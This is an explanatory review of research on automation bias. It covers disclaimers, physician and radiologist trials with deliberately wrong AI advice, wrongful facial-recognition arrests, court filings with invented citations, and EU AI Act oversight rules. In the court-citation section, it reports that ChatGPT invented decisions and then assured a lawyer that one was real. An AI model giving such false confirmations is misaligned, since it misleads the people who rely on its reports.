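A disclaimer that appears only in some answers could be more informative than a permanent notice if it appears when the answer is likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relationship with the share that were potentially harmful, so a patient would have learned practically nothing about an answer's safety from whether it had a disclaimer.

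### Advice that is wrong half the time

Bo and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues made half the advice in their trials bad to see how people respond to good and bad answers. Neither team meant to imitate a real chatbot. A warning that helps when half the advice is bad can do harm when only a little of the advice is bad.

The table below applies the rates from Bo and colleagues' trial to 100 cases in which a person disagrees with the advice. It counts a decision as right if the person follows good advice or rejects bad advice. For the jars, it uses the strictest definition of reliance.

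| | 50 of 100 pieces of advice are bad | 5 of 100 pieces of advice are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, plain advice | 55.0 | 64.9 |
| Logic, disclaimer | 63.5 | 70.3 |
| Logic, uncertain words highlighted | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Jars, plain advice | 57.5 | 48.1 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 59.0 | 41.0 |

On the jars, the disclaimer helps slightly in the first column and clearly hurts in the second, where there is much more good advice to reject. It breaks even when about 42 percent of the advice is bad. On the logic questions, highlighting likewise helps in the first column and hurts in the second. The disclaimer helps in both columns there, but most of its benefit in the second comes from people following more good advice, an increase that was not statistically significant. If that increase was due to chance, the disclaimer would improve fewer than one decision in 100.

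People's response to a disclaimer probably depends on the quality of the advice, but these calculations assume that it doesn't. Someone who has received bad advice on half their questions has some reason to take a disclaimer seriously. But if a chatbot is wrong once in 100 answers, a disclaimer on every answer is like an alarm that is false 99 percent of the time, and research on false alarms suggests that people will learn to ignore it.

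The relevant error rate, however, is how often the chatbot is wrong when it disagrees with the user, which can be far higher than its overall error rate. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 5 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the user's. If the user alone would be wrong 40 percent of the time, the chatbot is wrong in only about 7 percent of their disagreements, and a warning that makes her more likely to keep her own answer will usually make her less accurate. If she is an expert who is also wrong 5 percent of the time, the chatbot is wrong in half of their disagreements. Trials in which half the advice is wrong may therefore be a better guide to how warnings affect experts working with an equally accurate aid than to how they affect the public, although most of the participants have been members of the public.

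Using so much bad advice lets researchers run trials with fewer decisions. A trial needs about 270 decisions about bad advice in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 56 to 44 percent in the share of bad advice that people follow. That requires about 540 decisions per group in total if half the advice is bad, but about 27,000 if 1 percent is bad.

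## Doctors, police and lawyers using fallible aids

Doctors, police officers and lawyers are professionally trained and accountable for their mistakes, so they might handle a fallible aid better than most participants in the chatbot trials did. Most of the evidence on doctors comes from controlled trials, while the evidence on police and lawyers comes mainly from court records and newspaper investigations of cases that went wrong.

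### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

All 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources.

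The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. A trained doctor should be able to identify these errors, according to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
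|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which advice a participant had received. Both differences were clearly significant.

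The averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases with sound advice, it got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62 percent of the cases with flawed advice. About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the flawed advice could not have misled the rest. If those who didn't consult it did as well as the physicians with error-free advice, those who read the flawed recommendations were right only about half the time.

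Bad advice still affected the physicians after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

The same research group then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of judgments by three other language models.

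Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This supports the earlier evidence from pilots that professionals can use a warning that singles out particular pieces of advice. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, but only the traffic light could show physicians which recommendations to doubt. The traffic light was also something close to a second opinion from other models, so the improvement depends on how well those models spot errors. A hospital could not expect the same benefit if all the models tended to make the same mistakes.

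Asking physicians to judge for themselves when to trust an aid has worked less well. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a study of 20 physicians in Japan, half of whom did an exercise meant to match their trust to the aid's accuracy. Those who did the exercise diagnosed 41.5 percent of cases correctly, compared with 46 percent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were right about whether to trust the aid only 61.5 percent of the time.

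### When the sources seem to support a wrong answer

Anyone who tells people to check a chatbot's answer assumes that checking will reveal the error. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what happened when 46 physicians read the sources behind an AI's answers. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer from an assistant called CORA, with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

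CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the passages supported CORA's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one passage did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Apparent support also led physicians to accept more good advice. When they were wrong at first and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a passage supported it and 34 percent of the time if they did not.

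The researchers did not randomize whether a passage seemed supportive. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the passages more generously, despite instructions to judge them separately from the answer. The physician's change of mind may therefore partly explain why the passages seemed supportive.

Still, these physicians checked the sources, as a warning to do so would have required. In the cost rule, opening a source has a low d if the source can appear to confirm a mistake. Such errors also fit poorly with Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias, which requires available evidence against the aid. In these cases, the main evidence against CORA may have been the physician's own knowledge.

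### Junior students and misleading explanations

People with less knowledge are less equipped to challenge a persuasive explanation. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, according to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026). The students had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main clinical rotations.

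| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of errors that matched the misleading explanation's answer | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence, on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Students who saw misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong answer about 64 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for students who saw no explanation. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

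Teng and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations harm novices more than correct ones help them. But correct explanations raised accuracy by only two points, which is suspiciously small. If students readily adopted wrong answers that came with an explanation, they should have adopted right ones too. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one of the options.

The questions were also far too hard for these students. With no explanation, they scored about as well as if they had guessed among five options. They therefore had little chance of catching a mistake, so the trial is a better guide to how students handle questions beyond their knowledge than to how doctors work in a field they know.

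### Cancers that the software does not mark

In the trials above, the aid gave a wrong answer. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms can also mislead a reader by leaving a cancer unmarked. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004) with readers from the British screening program, who decide whether to recall a woman for further tests.

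The readers had already taken part in a large trial of the software. In training for it, they had learned how often the software typically marked a film and had seen examples of cases it often marked wrongly. They were told to examine each film as usual before looking at the marks. This warning was fairly specific, but it mainly concerned false marks.

In the new study, 20 readers used the software to examine 60 cases, 30 of which were cancers. The researchers chose cases in which the software failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers correctly. On average, the readers recalled only 52 percent of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers showed them to 19 other readers without the software. These readers recalled significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest for those the software had failed to mark.

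The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, which weakens the comparison. But 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so a shortage of highly qualified readers probably does not explain the poor results.

The readers' reliance on the software may also have been more reasonable than the results suggest. The software had missed roughly 30 percent of the cancers in the earlier trial but missed two thirds in the new set, and the researchers had tried to keep this from being obvious so that readers would behave as before. When the software flagged nothing, a reader who trusted that result as much as the earlier trial justified would have trusted it too much in the new set.

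Alberdi and colleagues (2009) describe how a reader can miss an unmarked cancer even after searching the whole film. A screening program can handle only a limited number of recalls. If the software's marks lead a reader to recall more women, she may become stricter about unmarked spots and dismiss a borderline one that she would have acted on without the software. An instruction to look carefully would not help her, because she has already seen the spot.

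The harm can be hard to find in an average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed the original trial, in which 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without the software. The trial had found no significant effect overall. The new analysis grouped the cancers by how many readers missed them without the software, and the readers by how well they told cancers from normal cases.

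The software raised the detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, but lowered the detection of 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six best readers. In this test, the first group made about 32 more detections and the second about 13 fewer.

The second result is less certain than the first because it rests on six people, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. Readers who do unusually well in one session also tend to do less well in the next, partly because they were lucky the first time. Povyakalo and colleagues judged this effect unlikely to matter much. The cancers that readers missed most often in one session should look easier in the next, which would work against the result they found.

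### Does experience protect against wrong suggestions?

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists with different amounts of experience responded to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

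| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The design encouraged them to trust the suggestions, because the first ten were correct and the error rate then rose to 30 percent. Someone who started with the loose estimate from the chemical-plant example, one error in ten cases, would have lowered it to 5 percent after those first ten.

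Two smaller studies found that experience protected people more completely from wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI that marked some harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports that wrong suggestions about ear infections did not mislead the most experienced physicians, who still benefited from correct ones.

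Experience may protect people better against an aid's wrong suggestion than against its failure to flag a problem. An experienced mammogram reader can recognize a marked spot as harmless, but when the software misses a cancer, there is no mark for her to question. The six readers whom the mammography software seemed to hinder were the most skilled in their trial. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. These few studies measured different things, and skill at reading films is not the same as years of practice, so the effect of experience suggested here is a conjecture.

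The order of work may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgment. Dzindolet's students likewise tended toward misuse when the aid's answer came first. But the software seems to have affected the mammography readers' decisions even though they were instructed to examine the films first.

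### A warning for radiologists

Unlike the mammography experiments above, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) randomized a warning. In the experiment, 92 radiologists rated both breasts in 15 mammography cases, and eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists first watched a video about the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI. Others watched one about its strengths, one about both, or no video.

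The videos made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Across the study, their ratings were correct 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 percent when it was wrong. Like the trial of ChatGPT's standard warning with medical students, this one was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers divided the 92 radiologists into seven groups of about 13, three of which tested explanations instead of videos.

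The gap between 78 and 28 percent also overstates how gullible the radiologists were. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by only one point on a five-point scale, so the images may have given the radiologists little reason to reject them.

The radiologists also made errors by rejecting correct suggestions. The percentages imply about 445 wrong ratings when the AI's suggestion was right, compared with about 530 when it was wrong. Overall, the radiologists were correct 64 percent of the time, and they would have reached 73 percent by accepting every suggestion. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70 percent of the time. A video that simply made them more suspicious of the AI could therefore have lowered their accuracy.

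### Facial recognition matches

Police use of facial recognition offers a rare chance to see how professionals respond to a written warning in real cases. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. If the person is not in the database, every face it returns belongs to somebody else. American police agencies therefore often print a warning on the results that a match is only a lead.

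In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed. The New York Times reported that year that the document containing the facial recognition match stated in capital letters that it was "not a positive identification" and did not give probable cause for an arrest. After receiving it, detectives showed a photo lineup that included Williams to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the surveillance video but had not witnessed the theft.

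The detectives' check was not independent of the software, which had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video. The contractor then compared him with the same video. She was likely to pick him whether or not he was the thief, so the lineup was unlikely to expose the mistake. A notice that a match is only a lead doesn't warn an officer about this. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would not make arrests based only on a match, or on a lineup that directly followed from one.

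In January 2025, The Washington Post published an investigation that used detailed records of facial recognition use from 23 police departments. It found that 15 of them had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated the departments' own policies. The newspaper counted at least eight wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by then.

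These findings show that the practice was not confined to one department. But 15 of 23 should not be read as the share of all departments that misuse matches, because few departments keep detailed records and those that do may differ from the rest. The figure also does not measure how many matches officers failed to check.

### Invented citations in court

A lawyer can check whether a court decision exists much more easily than a radiologist can check a mammogram. Suppose looking up a citation takes two minutes, which costs $10 in lawyer's time, and filing an invented one leads to a $5,000 fine. A search of a legal database will almost always reveal an invented case, so d is close to 1. By the cost rule, a check is worth making if more than one citation in 500 is invented. If courts noticed only a tenth of invented citations, the threshold would still be only one in 50, before counting harm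 to the client.

Some lawyers nevertheless file fake citations. In June 2023, in Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The check depended on the same aid that had made the mistake, as in the Detroit lineup.

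That lawyer said he had not realized that ChatGPT could invent cases. Lawyers who later filed invented cases had less excuse, because his case received wide publicity and courts and bar associations issued warnings. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for such filings, treating them as professional failures to verify rather than excusable errors by the tool.

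The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions dealing with AI-invented material had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total does not show how many lawyers ignored a warning.

### Counting the cases that went well

Court records and investigations show that some professionals fail to check an aid after a warning. They don't show how often this happens, because a lawyer who looks up a false citation and deletes it, or a detective who discards a bad match, leaves no record.

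The failure rate depends on how many documents people file with AI's help. 500 filings with invented citations would be one in 100 if people had filed 50,000 documents written with AI, but one in 10,000 if they had filed five million. Counts of failures also miss those that nobody noticed. A wrongly accused person who accepts a plea bargain may never learn that the case began with a facial recognition match.

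A rising count is equally hard to interpret, because the database could grow even if the warnings were working well. If lawyers used chatbots three times as often but each use was half as likely to lead to a false citation, the number of cases would still rise by 50 percent.

In the medical trials, researchers know how many decisions participants made. But they choose how often the aid is wrong, as in the chatbot trials, so a hospital would still need to know how often its own system gives bad advice.

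Courts could measure the rate of invented citations by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. The sample would have to be large, because if one filing in 1,000 contained an invented citation, a sample of 1,000 would still have a 37 percent chance of containing none. Police departments could log every search and record what other evidence officers had before making an arrest. To find out whether the notice on a match makes any difference, they would also have to vary it, for instance by replacing the standard wording on randomly chosen results with an instruction to record independent evidence before an arrest.

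## What the findings mean for human oversight of AI

American courts and police departments have mostly relied on warnings and their own policies. The European Union put human oversight into law through its AI Act of 2024. The Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. It divides these duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, the organizations that use it.

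### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, providers must supply instructions that state how accurate the system was in tests and which known circumstances could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. This comes close to a specific warning, the kind that has done better in experiments. But the instructions go to the deployer, so a radiologist may never see them, and an overall accuracy figure would not help her judge on which scans to doubt the system.

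Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

This last duty will probably produce general warnings about the user's bias rather than the aid's errors. Explaining the bias to Skitka's students and ordering them to verify the aid's advice only partly helped, and similar training did not detectably help professional aircrews. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. A provider can't control how many applications a deployer gives a clerk each day. An inspector can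 confirm that the training slides mention automation bias, but not that the clerk is still aware of it at the end of a shift.

The awareness duty also covers only over-reliance. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding that overseers should not interfere with a system when doing so would increase the risks or make it perform worse. The final text has no such clause, although the article's general aim of minimizing risk would also be a reason to avoid harmful overrides.

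For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is an order to check rather than a warning, but two people who compare the same pair of similar faces can easily make the same mistake, as the security contractor did in Detroit. The rule doesn't apply to police or border control where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

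None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training, so that providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

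### Green's objection and the reply to it

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people seem unable to do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and are poor judges of which is which. Second, the policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms. An agency that could not otherwise defend using an inaccurate risk score can point to the official who reviews each score. If a decision turns out badly, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

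Human oversight may also reassure the public without good reason. Aoki (2021) found that people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop, but that extra trust is misplaced if the human rarely catches the system's errors.

Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports any human oversight it plans. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

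Researchers who think that human oversight can work accept much of this criticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also warns that adding a person to a decision does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out to derive the conditions under which oversight is effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A benefits clerk, for example, needs the authority to change a decision, enough information to see that it is wrong, the ability to stay attentive and act on her judgment, and a real intention to prevent harm. A warning adds a little to the clerk's information and perhaps to her intention to prevent harm, but it does not help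 if her manager questions every override.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether human oversight works. An auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether the overseer has heard about over-reliance and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but an organization can satisfy every item without catching any errors. An auditor could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they notice and correct bad outputs. Such tests need expert staff, may not transfer between workplaces and may need repeating whenever the software or personnel changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a test where a checklist gives no clear result.

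Green also wants evidence, so the disagreement is mainly about how often oversight would pass such a test. Physicians scored higher when a traffic light appeared beside each recommendation, which shows that better design can help. But that trial did not show that the physicians improved on the AI's decisions. The second flaw Green identifies remains wherever an agency installs a reviewer without measuring what the reviewer achieves. Courts can limit the shifting of blame, though. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

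### Counting both kinds of error

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, overturning a correct decision counts against a reviewer just as missing a wrong one does.

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. One team of reviewers is suspicious of the system, and another is reluctant to overrule it. Whenever either team overturns a wrong decision, it substitutes the right one.

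| | Wrong decisions caught, of 100 | Right decisions overturned, of 9,900 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Suspicious team | 80 | 198 (2%) | 218 |
| Reluctant team | 25 | About 20 (0.2%) | About 95 |

The suspicious team catches more than three times as many errors but leaves more than twice as many as no review at all. If p is the share of decisions that are wrong, h the share of those that reviewers catch and f the share of right decisions that they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only if

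h × p > f × (1 − p).

When 1 percent of decisions are wrong, h has to be more than 99 times f. It is 125 times f for the reluctant team and only 40 times f for the suspicious one.

Yet the suspicious team is better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyzes oversight with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to give one answer over the other. Under the theory's usual assumptions, if the suspicious team became as reluctant to overturn decisions as the other team, it would catch about 51 errors and leave only about 69. It acts on doubts too weak to justify an override when 99 decisions in 100 are right. A warning that made this team more suspicious would increase the number of errors.

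The ranking also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the suspicious team leaves 398 units of harm, the reluctant team leaves about 770, and having no review leaves 1,000. The suspicious team does better than the reluctant team when a missed error is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a wrong override. An organization therefore has to decide how harmful each kind of error is before it can judge which reviewers are doing well.

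It also has to account for the time the work takes. At two minutes a case, the reluctant team would spend about 333 hours to reduce the number of errors by five.

A test of oversight would need to include many correct decisions to expose the suspicious team's weakness. Out of 500 correct decisions, the suspicious team would overturn about ten and the reluctant team about one. A test with only 50 would probably miss that difference.

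### Practice with failures, and planted errors

The best evidence for training people with an aid that sometimes fails comes from the Berlin simulations, in which students who had seen the aid give a false diagnosis early on were less likely to follow a later one. Because the effect seems largely specific to the function that failed, trainees would need to see every function fail.

But a chatbot that summarizes files, drafts letters and answers questions about eligibility has no complete list of functions, and an update can change how it fails. A trainer could start with the most harmful failures. Practice also takes staff away from their work and may lead them to expect more errors than they will meet, which would push them toward the results of the suspicious team in the example. The case for such practice with modern AI is still an inference from the simulations.

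Training also fades, and real errors may be too rare to refresh it. Airport security addresses this with threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, then shows the screener whether she found them.

Experiments on visual search suggest why planted errors could help. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, kept people from becoming too reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. People who report targets more readily also raise more false alarms, so planted errors can increase wrong overrides as well as correct ones.

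Planted errors also measure reviewers' performance, which practice before deployment cannot do. The measurement is rough unless many errors are planted. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 92 percent.

An organization that planted errors in an AI's decisions would have to keep them from reaching any applicant or patient. It would also have to make them look like the system's real mistakes, or reviewers would learn to recognize the fakes. It could not plant failures that nobody has discovered yet. Researchers have often put errors into AI advice to measure how people respond, as in the trials with physicians. Those studies don't show that planting errors in routine work makes people better overseers, so for AI that benefit is also an inference.

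### Making people answer first

The next measure, cognitive forcing, means designing a system so that users have to think before they can accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in an AI system, with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they asked.

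Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with these interventions than with explanations alone. But the interventions did not eliminate over-reliance, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the interventions may be least effective for the users who most need them.

More recent work gives less reason to think that answering first helps much. The physicians who used the dermatology assistant CORA always answered alone first, yet they gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) compared answering before and after the AI in a trial with 70 clinicians. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 82 percent when clinicians gave their assessment first and 85 percent when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant.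 The AI scored 90 percent by itself, so clinicians had few of its errors to catch. The trial therefore shows little about whether answering first protects clinicians from bad advice, but it gives no sign that doing so improves decisions when the advice is mostly good.

Answering first also loses much of the time that an AI could save, because the person has to work through every case. An organization could reduce this loss by requiring people to answer first only in a random sample of cases, or in cases where an error would be especially harmful.

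Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other ways to slow people down: "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider their reasoning, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the recommendation. A specific reason for doubt might help someone who would otherwise look at the contrary evidence and still defer to the AI. But they argue for these tools on philosophical grounds and do not test either one in the paper.

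### Putting the evidence within reach

A designer can make an answer easier to check instead of making it harder to accept. This lowers c, the cost of a check in the cost rule. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested an interface of this kind with 208 people. Each person saw eight factual claims, along with an AI's verdict of true or false and its stated certainty. Participants could open two documents the AI had used with one click on the same screen. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

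Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was behind links to other websites, and people clicked on links only 10 to 28 percent of the time. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong.

The experiment can't show how much of this discrimination was due to the documents, because every participant had access to them. Participants also knew they were evaluating an AI, and half of its verdicts were wrong. An official who has seen the AI get 200 cases right in a row may click less often. The comparison with earlier studies is also loose, since the tasks and participants differed.

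Fewer people opened all the documents when they received a written explanation along with the verdict and certainty (55 to 57 percent, compared with 83 percent without one). The explanations did not measurably change how often people used wrong verdicts. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations can make it feel complete without making it easier to check. That may be true in general, but the people in this study who skipped documents could also have found what they needed in the explanation.

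The main drawback appears when errors are rare. If reviewers behaved like Warren's participants and reviewed 10,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, they would send about 64 wrong verdicts and about 2,630 right ones for more research, or 42 cases for every error found. This is much less harmful than overturning 2,630 right verdicts, but somebody has to do the research. In practice, people would probably become less cautious as they learned how good the AI was, and would then send fewer verdicts for research, both right and wrong.

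Evidence that is easy to consult also helps only if it reveals the error to the user, and it did not for some of CORA's users and some of the Berlin students. Designers should therefore test both whether people open the evidence and whether they detect errors with it.

### When the AI is better than its overseer

All of these measures work best when the overseer can recognize an error. Sterz and colleagues point out that many AI systems are meant to make decisions that are in some way better than those of human experts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses came in tasks where the AI was better than people, while the combination tended to improve on both where people were better.

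Most of those experiments used AI that erred far more often than the best systems do on routine work. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, it makes ten errors in 10,000. Reviewers who overturn only one right decision in 1,000 would add about ten errors, so they would have to catch all ten of the system's errors to keep the total from rising. The reluctant team in the earlier example, which overturns two in 1,000, would add about 20 errors and so raise the total even if it caught all ten.

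Experience does little to help. A reviewer who handles 50 decisions a day would encounter one error every 20 working days on average, and if she caught half of them, she would notice one every 40. By then, the system or her job may have changed. She would learn mainly that the system is usually right and have little chance to learn what its errors look like.

Rare errors can still justify a check if they are serious enough. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a check that reveals 30 percent of errors and costs 3 units is worthwhile when an error costs more than 10,000 units. But if the overseer cannot follow the system's reasoning and has no independent evidence, her check will reveal almost none of the errors, and no realistic increase in the stakes will make it worthwhile. A second AI system could check the first, but it will miss any errors that both tend to make.

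People could treat disagreement with a system as a reason to investigate rather than to override it. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a person who is right 95 percent of the time answers the same questions without seeing its answers. If their errors are independent, they would disagree about 509 times. The system would be wrong in only nine or ten of those cases, so following the person each time would add about 490 errors overall. But because the disagreements would include nearly all of the system's errors, an organization with a better way to settle them, such as a further medical test, would need to use it on only about 5 percent of cases. If difficult questions mislead both the person and the system, their errors are not independent, and this method will miss more of them. It also requires somebody to answer every question, so it suits decisions where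 errors are serious enough to justify the extra work.

Overseers can also watch the system's results as a whole. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers or others monitor many outputs and change the system if necessary. Systemic oversight can reveal patterns that no reviewer could see in a single case, such as a gradual decline in accuracy or worse results for one group of people. To monitor fairness, however, somebody first has to choose a definition of it. Langer and colleagues note that there are several, and that a system cannot satisfy them all at once.

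Suppose an organization thoroughly investigates 300 randomly chosen decisions a month and raises an alarm if it finds two or more errors. If the system is still wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the organization will raise a false alarm in about 4 percent of months. If the error rate has risen to one in 100, the organization will notice within a month about 80 percent of the time. An audit of this size doesn't require anyone to stay alert through thousands of correct decisions, but it would not prevent individual errors or reliably detect a small rise in the error rate.

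An audit requires a way to find out the right answer. A lender can learn whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but to learn whether applicants it would normally reject would repay, it has to approve a random few of them.
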